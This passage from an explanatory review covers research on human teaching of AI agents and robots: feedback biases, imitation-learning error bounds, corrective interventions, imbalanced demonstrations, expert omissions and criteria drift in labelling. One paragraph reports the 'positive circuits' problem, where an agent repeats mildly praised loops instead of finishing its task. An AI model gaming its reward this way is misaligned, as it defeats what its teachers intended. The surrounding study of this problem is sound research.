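| Lines cleared | 16 | 1.7 times baseline | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times baseline | 645 |

The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance, but the uncertainty group's extra feedback clearly didn't produce the better agents the researchers had expected. They measured uncertainty as the distance from the current position to the nearest positions that had already received feedback, so any key press would lower the uncertainty bar, whether or not the judgement was right. Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to lower the bar rather than improve the agent's play.

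AI2T's score is closer to what a teacher needs because it reflects whether the rules that still fit the examples give the same answer. However, a mistaken Yes can raise that score too. Showing uncertainty can help people find the cases to check, but they still have to judge those cases correctly.

### Does praise outweigh criticism?

The Tetris agents learned from *reward*, meaning that the teacher grades with a positive or negative number instead of a plain Yes or No, and can usually also give no reward. AI2T has the teacher grade every proposal, so a general reluctance to criticise can affect its examples less than in a system where people can stay silent.

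Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up and use them, and participants sent rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse. About 70% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. This counted against the researchers' first explanation, that the rewards were mostly positive because she improved.

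They suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or gave up on criticism because it had no visible effect. Encouragement can't be the whole explanation. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris agent and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of one. The second group had no learner to encourage, yet positive reward outweighed negative reward in both groups. Some of the praise may have been deserved, since the comparison doesn't account for how good the moves were.

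Teachers also use positive rewards to suggest what the agent should do next, not only to judge what it has just done. Fifteen of Sophie's 18 teachers rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. The learning program applied the reward to Sophie's last action or current state. It couldn't distinguish hints from approval, so some of its positive examples were actions or states the teachers hadn't meant to approve.

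People's tendency to give positive reward can leave an agent short of negative examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone also trace the "positive circuits" problem to this tendency. If an agent adds up all the reward it expects in future, repeating a loop of mildly praised actions can be worth more to it than finishing the task. The agent then learns to avoid finishing, even though the teacher only meant to approve each step.

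### The same step, praised and then criticised

People also judge a step by what they have come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. After every move, participants set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (strong praise).

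The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it took a safe detour) or good (it took the best route), depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the marks for its first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Average mark for the same step | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
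| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People usually praised the step after a bad history, when it was an improvement, and criticised it after the other two histories. This may also help explain the early praise for Sophie, because a beginner has plenty of room to improve. People don't always lean towards praise, though, since two of the three groups gave negative feedback on average.

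Such marks contradict one another if the learner treats each one as a fixed fact about the action. A teacher might approve an expense agent's first attempt to flag large claims because the agent has finally flagged something, then reject the same attempt a week later because it flagged claims below the limit. The approval would add those claims to the training set as correct examples of what to flag. Column addition has a fixed standard of correctness, so AI2T is less likely to have this problem than an agent whose teachers use the same button for "better" and "right".

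### Does feedback fade as the agent improves?

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as usual. *V*(*s*) is the average value of what the agent currently does in that situation. Suppose the right step has a value of 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent takes each half the time, the average is 5. Each step's score is its value minus the average, so the right step scores 5 and the wrong one −5. Once the agent is right 90% of the time, the average is 9, so the right step scores only 1 and the wrong one −9.

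On this account, people praise the agent less as it improves but criticize its remaining mistakes more strongly. Negative examples would then become scarce because the agent makes fewer mistakes, not because people stop caring about them. But teachers may also tire and stop watching closely, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain why feedback tapered off in earlier studies.

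Giving less praise over time can damage what the agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot and an older learning method, TAMER, which predicts how much reward each action will receive and picks the action with the highest prediction. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one ordinary reward for staying. Because this was less than predicted, the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for moving, and the robot drove forward. The researchers designed this scenario to expose the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs, but the teacher did nothing unreasonable.

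A teacher's silence is also ambiguous. One teacher may say nothing because a step was fine, and another because it was not worth a reward. *Learning Something from Nothing* argues that learning programs should allow for differences in how people train, and describes a model that also draws information from missing feedback.

Feedback fades over time in some studies but not in others. Thomaz and colleagues expected a decline with Sophie, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. They think people gave more once they saw that their feedback was working. In the Tetris study by Li and colleagues, feedback declined in all three groups, most slowly in the group that saw the agent's uncertainty. The two results don't contradict each other, because Sophie's teachers trained her in a single session, while the Tetris players could drop in and out for a week.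 Neither study distinguishes teachers who were satisfied from those who were bored.

Knox and colleagues tried to reverse the decline in feedback in a second experiment, with 79 people. In one group, the Tetris agent chose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. In a second group, the agents made bad moves on a schedule copied from the first group, regardless of what their own trainers did. In a third, the agents always chose the move they predicted would please the trainer most. Feedback didn't differ significantly between the three groups. In a further analysis of 36 successful trainers, those whose agents chose worse moves in response to less frequent feedback gave somewhat more feedback, but the difference was marginal, with only ten people in that group.

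The agents that misbehaved also learned to play worse. Knox and colleagues suggest that the bad moves may have frustrated trainers into giving poorer feedback, or that the extra feedback may have been about the wrong moves. To play well, an agent has to tell the best move from the second best, and criticism of an obviously terrible move doesn't help with that. If the second explanation is right, an agent that makes more mistakes to attract more corrections will mostly get examples of clearly bad moves, when it lacks examples close to the boundary between good and bad.

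## Robot studies: demonstrations without failures, recoveries or unusual situations

Trainers could see the Tetris agents' mistakes, but a robot that learns only from demonstrations gets its examples from someone who is trying to avoid mistakes. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of good driving rarely shows how to get back from the edge.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found this problem in two video games. In the first, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a program learned to predict the steering from a small image of the screen. Recording more laps didn't make the program fall off less often, because most laps were alike and did little to show how to recover. In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that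 could simulate the result of every move. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the demonstrations included no jumps from there. Carelessness or forgetfulness can't explain this gap, since the planner left out those jumps by playing too well to need them.

### How small mistakes add up

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the program is wrong in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator visits, and the task takes *T* steps. At each step, there is a chance of about ε that the robot makes its first mistake. That mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went. The examples don't settle what to do there, so in the worst case the robot gets every remaining step wrong too. A first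 mistake at step *t* then leads to *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. Adding this up over every possible first mistake gives at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell had proved the general version earlier in 2010. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the robot's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *T*²ε.

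For example, suppose the program makes a mistake once in a thousand steps. In a 100-step task, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if it stayed on the demonstrated path after each one, but about 4.9 if it never recovered from the first. In a 200-step task, the averages would be 0.2 and almost 19.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the situations that the learner itself reaches:

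1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. The program trains again on all the examples collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the researchers keep the version that does best in validation.

The extra cost is then at most about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When a demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If the robot has dropped a glass, *u* may be as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the advantage disappears.

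After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the early rounds produced many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the planner make some of the moves gave more varied examples and slightly better play.

These are old results with simple controllers, but collecting examples where the learner goes wrong is still a common idea in robotics. Labeling those examples is easy for a planning program, which can label thousands of situations, but hard for a person, who has to judge the right steering angle while something else is steering.

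### Later work on the bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with *logarithmic loss*, the error from behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to the task's length, rather than its square. Logarithmic loss penalises a program heavily for giving a low probability to the action the demonstrator took. The result assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that the program applies one rule throughout the task, and that the rules it can learn include the demonstrator's. If the total reward at stake is fixed, the task's length makes no difference. In general, querying the demonstrator as DAgger does can't improve on this without further assumptions.

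The result fits the kart and Mario failures, because a program that imitates accurately enough rarely leaves the demonstrated path. The linear controller in the kart game may have been unable to represent what the driver was doing. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interactive teaching to have practical benefits that the theory doesn't yet capture.

For physical robots, the old bound on error can also be too low, because a steering angle, unlike a chess move, will almost never match the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that error can grow exponentially with task length, even when the machine naturally damps out disturbances and the expert moves smoothly. In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible machines, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't reveal which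 one it has. Any strategy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two machines unstable.

This result applies to smooth, fairly simple rules that depend only on the current state. It need not hold for more complex rules, or for simple ones if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the machine doesn't damp out disturbances by itself, ordinary expert demonstrations may not be enough, whatever the learning method.

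Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that don't require questioning the expert repeatedly. The first is *action chunking*, in which the robot commits to a short sequence of actions before it takes in new observations. This is enough when the robot is stable on its own. When it isn't, the researchers add small random disturbances during the demonstrations, so that the expert has to keep correcting and the recording includes those corrections. In tests on two simulated robots, adding disturbances worked about as well as DAgger or better.

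Adding noise to the robot's movements is therefore an easy way to get a skilled demonstrator to show recoveries. But it only creates situations close to the usual path, and can't put an unexpected object in front of the robot.

### What untrained people show a robot

*Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations* (Scherf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) looked at which situations people include without being told. In a pilot study, 22 people showed a robot arm how to throw away an empty drinks carton, each doing it by hand three times in front of a camera. They were asked to vary the demonstrations but not told how. The bin had a lid, which the robot would have to put aside if it was on.

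Five people didn't deliberately vary anything, because they forgot or didn't know what to vary. Nine changed how they grasped or released the carton, and seven changed the path of their hand. Only four used the lid, and in some of those demonstrations they just put it on the bin at the end, which doesn't show how to take it off.

The researchers later asked the same people for three demonstrations that began with the lid on the bin. They wanted these recordings for training the part of the system that recognises actions, but the request also suggests that people were able to move the lid and only had trouble thinking of it.

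Some people may also have left things out because of how they pictured the robot. Ten of the 22 said they performed the task as they expected the robot to do it, while the other 12 did it as they usually would. In earlier tests, some people moved along only one axis at a time, apparently to imitate a robot.

The system turns the recordings into a *behaviour tree*, a control structure that repeatedly checks which conditions hold and chooses an action accordingly. Each precondition is a set of ranges, such as from the smallest to the largest distance between carton and bin in the demonstrations. Some people moved the carton by less than 10 centimetres from one demonstration to the next, so a range could be very narrow. The system also drops the lowest and highest 5% of values to remove tracking errors, and this might discard an unusual position that someone showed on purpose.

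From the pilot, Scherf and colleagues identified three common ways for such a tree to fail, and they designed a repair for each:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variation | The carton is further to one side than in any demonstration | The user confirms the right action, and the program widens the range |
| The robot moves differently from the person | The gripper stops at a different position above the bin | The user confirms that the action worked, and the program adjusts the result it expects |
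| A necessary action is missing | The lid is on the bin | The user demonstrates the missing part |

They then tested the finished system with 20 people. The robot paused whenever a condition failed and asked for help on a tablet. Everyone got the robot to complete the task, but ten of them used a ready-made tree. The program had failed to build one from their demonstrations, mainly because it misidentified the actions in them.

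For the ten trees that the program built, users changed an average of 4.67 preconditions in the robot's first run and 1.78 in the second. Most of the first-run failures came from differences between the robot's movements and the person's, so the improvement is good evidence that people can fix mismatches when a robot asks about them, but weaker evidence about situations they forgot. The researchers gave an example of the lid repair but did not report how well the 20 participants could do it. Asking for help can also introduce errors. One user confused two actions and gave wrong answers, which made the same precondition fail repeatedly until the user noticed.

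### Stepping in when the robot goes wrong

A person can also let the robot try the task and take over when something goes wrong, so they don't have to imagine failures in advance. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a 2019 variant of DAgger, the person decides when to intervene and no longer has to label every situation. The corrections start when the robot is already in trouble, so they contain the recoveries that skilled demonstrations lack.

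But a fairly competent robot needs few corrections, and the imbalance found in graded proposals returns. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compare three ways to deal with this. HG-DAgger learns from the corrected steps and throws the others away. *Intervention-weighted regression* keeps both and reweights the corrections so that the two groups balance. Each correction has the weight

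*α* = uncorrected steps / corrected steps.

The researchers' own method, CEILing, uses the same weight and adds a button for marking a stretch of behaviour as bad without correcting it. The program then ignores that stretch.

Twelve people trained a simulated robot arm after five minutes of practice with the controls. Each interactive method started from ten demonstrations and then ran for 100 attempts. For comparison, the researchers also trained behaviour cloning on ten and on 100 demonstrations. The table gives the average percentage of successful test runs:

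| Task | 10 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | CEILing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78 | 88 | 74 | 88 | 92 |
| Push a button | 25 | 80 | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| Take the lid off a pan | 28 | 56 | 71 | 80 | 91 |
| Unplug a charger | 20 | 74 | 66 | 81 | 90 |

Intervention-weighted regression did better than HG-DAgger on all four tasks. Unlike HG-DAgger, it keeps the uncorrected steps and reweights the corrections. The experiment didn't test keeping all the data at equal weight, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed. HG-DAgger clearly beat training on 100 demonstrations on only one task, which suggests that corrections alone are a poor replacement for ordinary examples.

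In the simulated tasks, people corrected between 14% and 25% of steps, depending on the task and method. On a real robot arm, the range was 3% to 30%. At 3%, each correction, even a clumsy one, would count about 32 times as much as an ordinary step. More corrections didn't mean better results. When the real robot learned to reach for an object, people corrected 30% of steps with HG-DAgger, and the robot succeeded in 72% of test runs. With CEILing, they corrected 4% of steps, and it succeeded in 98%.

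Intervention-weighted regression treats a step as good if nobody corrected it. But the participants said they couldn't always correct the robot, for example when it had pushed an object off the table or twisted its gripper into a position that was hard to undo. With CEILing, they could press a button to mark a step as bad without correcting it, and they did so for up to 7% of steps. Less skilled users pressed the button more often, so a method without it would probably treat more of their bad steps as good.

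Interventions also cover only the failures that happen during training, because the person has no occasion to step in if a situation never comes up. They still helped on the real arm, where behaviour cloning from 100 demonstrations picked up a cube in 28% of test runs and the three interactive methods did so in 86% to 98%. The researchers put the objects in random positions for each attempt, which gave the robot a variety of failures to recover from.

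### Rare behaviours in a large set of demonstrations

Even when a set of demonstrations includes a rare situation, the robot may still learn it badly. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, divide a set into distinct behaviours, such as reaching to the left and reaching to the right. If behaviour *i* makes up a share *ρᵢ* of the recorded steps and the robot's average error on it is *Eᵢ*, behaviour cloning minimises

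*L* = *ρ*₁*E*₁ + *ρ*₂*E*₂ + … + *ρₖEₖ*.

No error can be negative, so *Eᵢ* is at most *L*/*ρᵢ*. If training ends with *L* = 0.01, the error can't exceed 0.02 on a behaviour that makes up half of the set, but it could be as high as 0.5 on one that makes up 2%.

Under this bound, a rare behaviour can go badly wrong but doesn't have to. A flexible program that imitates everything almost perfectly has an *L* close to zero, which leaves little room for error on any behaviour. The bias is unavoidable in the paper's simplest case, where the robot has one adjustable setting and training sets it to the weighted average of what each behaviour needs. If moving left needs −1, moving right needs +1 and 90% of the steps go left, the setting ends up at −0.8, which is wrong for both.

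The researchers tested the effect with a simulated arm. The demonstrations came from a program that had already learned the tasks, so the experiments examine the effects of an imbalance, not how people produce one. In one task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. A balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position, while an imbalanced one had nine for one position and 27 for each of the others. In the second task, the arm had to open a drawer or move a slider, depending on whether a light was on. The balanced set had 15 demonstrations of each action, and the imbalanced one had 10 of one and 20 of the other. The arm did significantly worse at the scarce behaviour in all five cases. Part of this drop could be due to the smaller number of demonstrations of that behaviour, rather than their smaller share of the set.

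Repeating the scarce demonstrations until their share was equal should help separate the two explanations. According to the paper's text, this worked about as well as the balanced set in four cases out of five. But the chart's caption gives the imbalanced set as the comparison. If the caption is right, repetition made no clear difference in those four cases. In the fifth case, with the block on the right, repetition did worse. A switch often got in the arm's way there, and Parekh and colleagues suggest that the robot needed more varied demonstrations rather than more copies.

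Automatic reweighting has a further problem, because a rare demonstration may be an important exception or a mistake. Re-Mix, one such method, gives more weight to behaviours on which the robot does worse than a reference program trained on the original set. It improved performance on the scarce slider movement but made it somewhat worse on the drawer. When the researchers mixed 100 good demonstrations of picking up the block with 50 poor ones, reweighting increased the influence of the poor ones and made the robot worse at all three positions.

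The researchers' own method first estimates how well the robot could learn each group of demonstrations, then tries to make it fall short of that level by the same amount in every group. In a similar mix, where a third of the demonstrations were poor, the method gave the poor ones only about 6% of the weight. It did significantly better than Re-Mix at two of the three block positions, but differences between the methods in the drawer and slider task could have been due to chance. It also needs demonstrations that are already sorted into groups.

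Developers of large robot models face the same choices and often balance their data by intuition. Parekh and colleagues give the example of OpenVLA, an open model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. It performed better after its developers sharply reduced the share of training data that came from DROID, even though DROID is a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations.

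### Learning when to stop

A robot could at least detect when it faces a situation nobody has shown it how to handle, and wait. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from one demonstration without faults. The robot repeats the movement while a camera near its gripper records the scene. A person can stop the robot and label the scene as safe or risky, and the robot also pauses to request a label when its risk estimate is too high.

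The system reduces each image to 12 numbers and passes them to a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction *μ* and its uncertainty *σ*. The risk score is *μ* + *σ*, kept between 0 and 1, and the robot pauses above 0.5. An unfamiliar image raises *σ*, so it can trigger a pause even if nobody has labelled anything like it. With only safe examples, the estimator would always predict "safe", so the researchers had to add plain white and plain black images labelled as risky.

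They trained the system on 18 further runs, in many of which they had deliberately created faults such as a missing peg or a door in the wrong position. They then tested it on faults of the kinds it had seen and on new ones, such as a human hand or tangled cables in view. An ordinary neural network served as the comparison. The table shows the percentage that each classified correctly:

| Task | ILeSiA, known faults | Neural network, known faults | ILeSiA, new faults | Neural network, new faults |
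|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 91.8 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 39.5 |
| Open a door | 99.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 28.2 |
| Place a peg | 94.6 | 93.9 | 73.9 | 52.1 |

On the 100 examples of new faults, ILeSiA got about 85 right and the neural network about 38. The two methods are close on known faults, so a test without new ones would have made the network look almost as good.

A hand is easy to recognise as new because it looks so different from everything in the demonstration. Boundary cases, such as a turned peg, are harder. The robot can still pick up a slightly turned peg but fails once the angle is more than about 30 degrees off, and the compressed images often blurred the peg's rotation. With one training video for this task, the system recognised hands but missed the known kinds of fault. With four videos, it caught nearly all of them. So it could detect some rare cases without any example,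 but it needed labelled examples to tell usable pegs from unusable ones.

Vanc and colleagues staged the faults in a laboratory and did not test whether untrained users would label them well. The robot also can't learn what to do next from a label of "risky". When it pauses for a real fault, a person still has to straighten the peg or open the door. Unless someone also demonstrates that repair, the robot will need the same help next time.

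## Interviews and expert accounts: why teachers leave cases out

Most of the people who showed a robot arm how to throw away a drinks carton never used the lid of the bin. Some probably didn't think of it. Others may have assumed that any learner would know what to do with a lid, or may not have decided whether lids were part of the task. Each of these reasons needs a different remedy, but the recordings look the same in every case.

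At least seven explanations for missing cases are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same teacher. Each predicts what should happen if someone changes one thing about the session:

| Explanation | Change to the session | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher pictures a humanlike learner | Tell half the teachers that the learner is a person and half that it is a program | The two halves choose different examples |
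| The teacher loses track of the contrasts already shown | Keep earlier examples in view | The teacher supplies the missing contrasts |
| The case doesn't come to mind | Show the teacher the case | The teacher answers readily, and gives the same answer weeks later |
| The teacher hasn't decided the case | Show the teacher the case | The teacher hesitates, answers differently later or changes earlier labels |
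| The teacher's skill is partly tacit | Have the teacher handle the case as well as describe the task | The teacher handles it correctly but leaves the decision out of the description |
| The screen doesn't show what the answer depends on | Display the missing information | The teacher starts to include cases that differ in it |
| The agent already looks competent | Show the teacher a mistake the agent still makes | The teacher carries on teaching |

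*Tacit* knowledge is knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. No study seems to have made all seven comparisons on the same task. The evidence comes from separate experiments, interviews and *think-aloud* sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. Much of it therefore depends on how well people can explain themselves.

### What people can report about their own teaching

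The people who taught a robot which objects it could grasp said they wanted to start with clear examples. There is little reason to doubt them, because they had that intention in mind while choosing the examples. People find it much harder to report why they didn't do something. Psychologists disagree about how much people know about their own thinking. Some argue that people mostly name a cause that sounds plausible, and are right only when the real cause is both plausible and easy to notice. Others trust such reports more, but only about things the person was paying attention to at the time. On either view, a teacher who never thought of an edge case has no memory of leaving it out, and can only guess at the reason, much as an outsider would.

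Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied researchers of varying experience as they designed a simulated experiment and analysed its data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent when their thinking was more abstract, such as when assessing a situation. This is worrying for anyone teaching an agent *when* to act, because a precondition often depends on this sort of judgement.

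People may also report no difficulty when they had some, as many of the guided teachers of cartoon faces did. Interviews are good evidence of what teachers intended, noticed or found hard, but to find out why a case is missing, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the case appears.

### Explanations that depend on the session

The evidence that teachers picture a humanlike learner is mostly indirect. Some of the carton teachers said they had adapted their movements to the robot, but this doesn't show that adapting made them leave out the lid.

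The evidence for memory overload is better, because the face teachers' complaints and mistakes both concerned the near misses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), three of nine practitioners grading a language model's outputs found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time. Nobody tested whether grading that way would have changed their grades.

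The evidence about the screen's role comes from what people did. AI2T's users graded more thoroughly once a panel listed every proposal, though the panel wasn't the only change. A screen can also fail to show that an old error has returned. Weitekamp and colleagues point out that the teacher may have moved on by then and not know to go back.

Teachers have a reason to stop teaching when an agent looks competent, and one AI2T user said that low certainty scores had kept them from doing so. The user could easily have noticed that effect, but a teacher who stops because everything looks fine has nothing unusual to report.

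### What experts leave out of their descriptions

Surgeons can perform operations they can't fully describe. After years of practice, the steps blend together and need little conscious attention. *Cognitive task analysis* is a set of methods for recovering this knowledge, usually through interviews that cover the decisions behind a task as well as its visible steps. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that surgical training relies on complete descriptions from experts, but that research in several fields suggests experts often leave out critical judgements and decisions.

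*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measures these omissions in the teaching of cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared transcripts of the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled with the help of three other surgeons.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out |
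|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The experts said how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Overall, they mentioned about 40% of the list in their lessons. When the researchers interviewed them later, they described 44% without prompting and still only 66% with it. The pressure of teaching probably doesn't explain most of the omissions, since the experts left out nearly as much when they only had to talk.

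The 73% represents only 11 omissions out of 15, because the study had three experts and five decision steps. The list of steps came from other surgeons, so it may include some that these three would do differently. The comparison used transcripts, which miss any action an expert showed but didn't mention. A screen recording would capture that action for an agent, but not an unspoken decision. The researchers counted the steps of one procedure, not its edge cases. The result is still relevant to edge cases because a procedure can branch at a decision, and a learner who never hears about the decision doesn't know there was another branch.

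In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate that experts leave out about 70% of the decisions they make in a complex task. The figure comes from the description of a course that teaches cognitive task analysis, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from people who favour the method. Applying it directly to office work or column addition would be a mistake.

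Whether the recovered steps help learners is a separate question. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, includes five studies in which trainees knew more about a procedure after such training, but none of the five had a control group, so they can't show that ordinary teaching would have done worse. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, also point out that earlier comparisons didn't separate the content of the lessons from how designers presented it. They analysed the lessons from an ongoing experiment and found that the more specific content explained significantly more of the benefit than the presentation did.

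Researchers rarely consider it enough to interview one expert. In all seven articles in the meta-analysis that described the interviews, researchers interviewed several experts about each procedure and then reconciled their accounts. When one employee teaches an agent alone, no colleagues can add what that employee leaves out. But tacit decisions still show in what the employee does, so the agent could learn more by presenting a difficult invoice and recording how the employee handles it than by asking for the rule.

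### Cases that someone else has to raise

If a teacher doesn't think of a case, someone or something else can raise it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had language models ask users what they wanted, for example through open questions or invented edge cases. In preregistered experiments, the answers were often more informative than prompts or labels that users produced on their own. Users said that being questioned took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

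Other people can help teachers notice cases they might leave out. Park (2024) describes a system that gave 16 machine learning practitioners feedback from a crowd on their sets of labels. The system helped them spot conflicts and edge cases they could have overlooked.

People can reliably report whether a case surprised them, so these reports are fairly strong evidence that some cases don't come to mind without prompting. The reports don't show whether the user already had an answer. The carton teachers evidently did, since they could deal with the lid once the researchers asked for it. Someone who had never considered the case might make up an answer on the spot, and the label would look the same as if they'd already had one.

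### Definitions that change during labelling

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a teacher training a program to recognise web pages about gardening. The teacher first labels the pages of botanical gardens as positive examples, but later decides they are negative, and then has to find and correct all the earlier labels on such pages.

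This is *concept evolution*, in which a person's idea of a category changes as they label examples of it. Simard and colleagues mention that this can happen when people discover new groups of rare positive examples or change their minds. In the gardening example, the teacher couldn't have labeled a botanical garden correctly at the start because they hadn't yet settled on a label.

The problem takes longer to fix when other people do the labelling. Simard and colleagues describe a typical project in which the person in charge writes guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling. That person then examines the results and, if the guidelines turn out to be wrong, has to start again. A full round of building and testing typically takes weeks.

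They recommend dividing the category into smaller ones. The teacher puts botanical gardens in their own group from the start, and can later move all of those pages from positive to negative in one step. The extra groups don't help the learning program, but they make it much easier for the teacher to reverse a decision.

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, used five experiments to study concept evolution, in which people's idea of a category changes as they label examples. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, gives figures from one test, in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and about 37 pages a different one.

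Carelessness alone could produce some changes, but it should move about as many pages from yes to no as from no to yes. For six of the nine experts, significantly more changes went in one direction than the other, which is good evidence that those six had become stricter or more lenient, though it doesn't show why.

Kulesza and colleagues also tested a screen that lets people sort examples into named groups within "yes" and "no", then move, merge or split the groups. People revised their labels more often with it than with ordinary labelling, and their labels were more consistent. So people can revise a definition without making their labels inconsistent, as long as they can find all the examples the revision affects.

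### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues saw a similar change within a single session while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs good or bad while thinking aloud, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

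Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. These participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. That may have been a more sensible standard, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. If teachers lower their standards to suit an agent, they can come to accept its mistakes just because the mistakes are common.

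A sixth participant was unsure what to do about hashtags, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others agreed that the output should contain no hashtags but meant different things. One didn't want "#Nike" to count as an entity at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol. Shankar and colleagues attribute such mismatches to tacit criteria, but also note that the first of the two refined the criterion only after grading several outputs. That participant may have held the stricter view all along or formed it during the session, and it is hard to tell which from a think-aloud transcript.

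Someone can also mark outputs consistently without having a settled view. One participant twice marked an output bad to match earlier marks rather than because it seemed bad. The two people who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and another participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The study can't show whether the new criteria lasted, because each person took part in only one session of about an hour. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both domain experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper asks whether such changes are real drift or a reaction to the particular outputs. Researchers could find out by giving different people different random samples of outputs. If people's criteria became more alike, the outputs would probably be helping them discover requirements of the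 task, whereas criteria that depended on the sample would be reactions to the outputs each person saw.

Later work has found the same pattern in a real project, where the changes look more like clarification. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewing a chatbot made their criteria more descriptive. They also noticed where they disagreed with an automated judge when they compared its scores with the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that scoring rules become more complex as the data become more varied, because the rules have to handle every edge case and the interactions between criteria. If so, even someone with firm opinions on each criterion may not yet have an answer for a case where two criteria conflict.

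### A new standard, better judgement or noise

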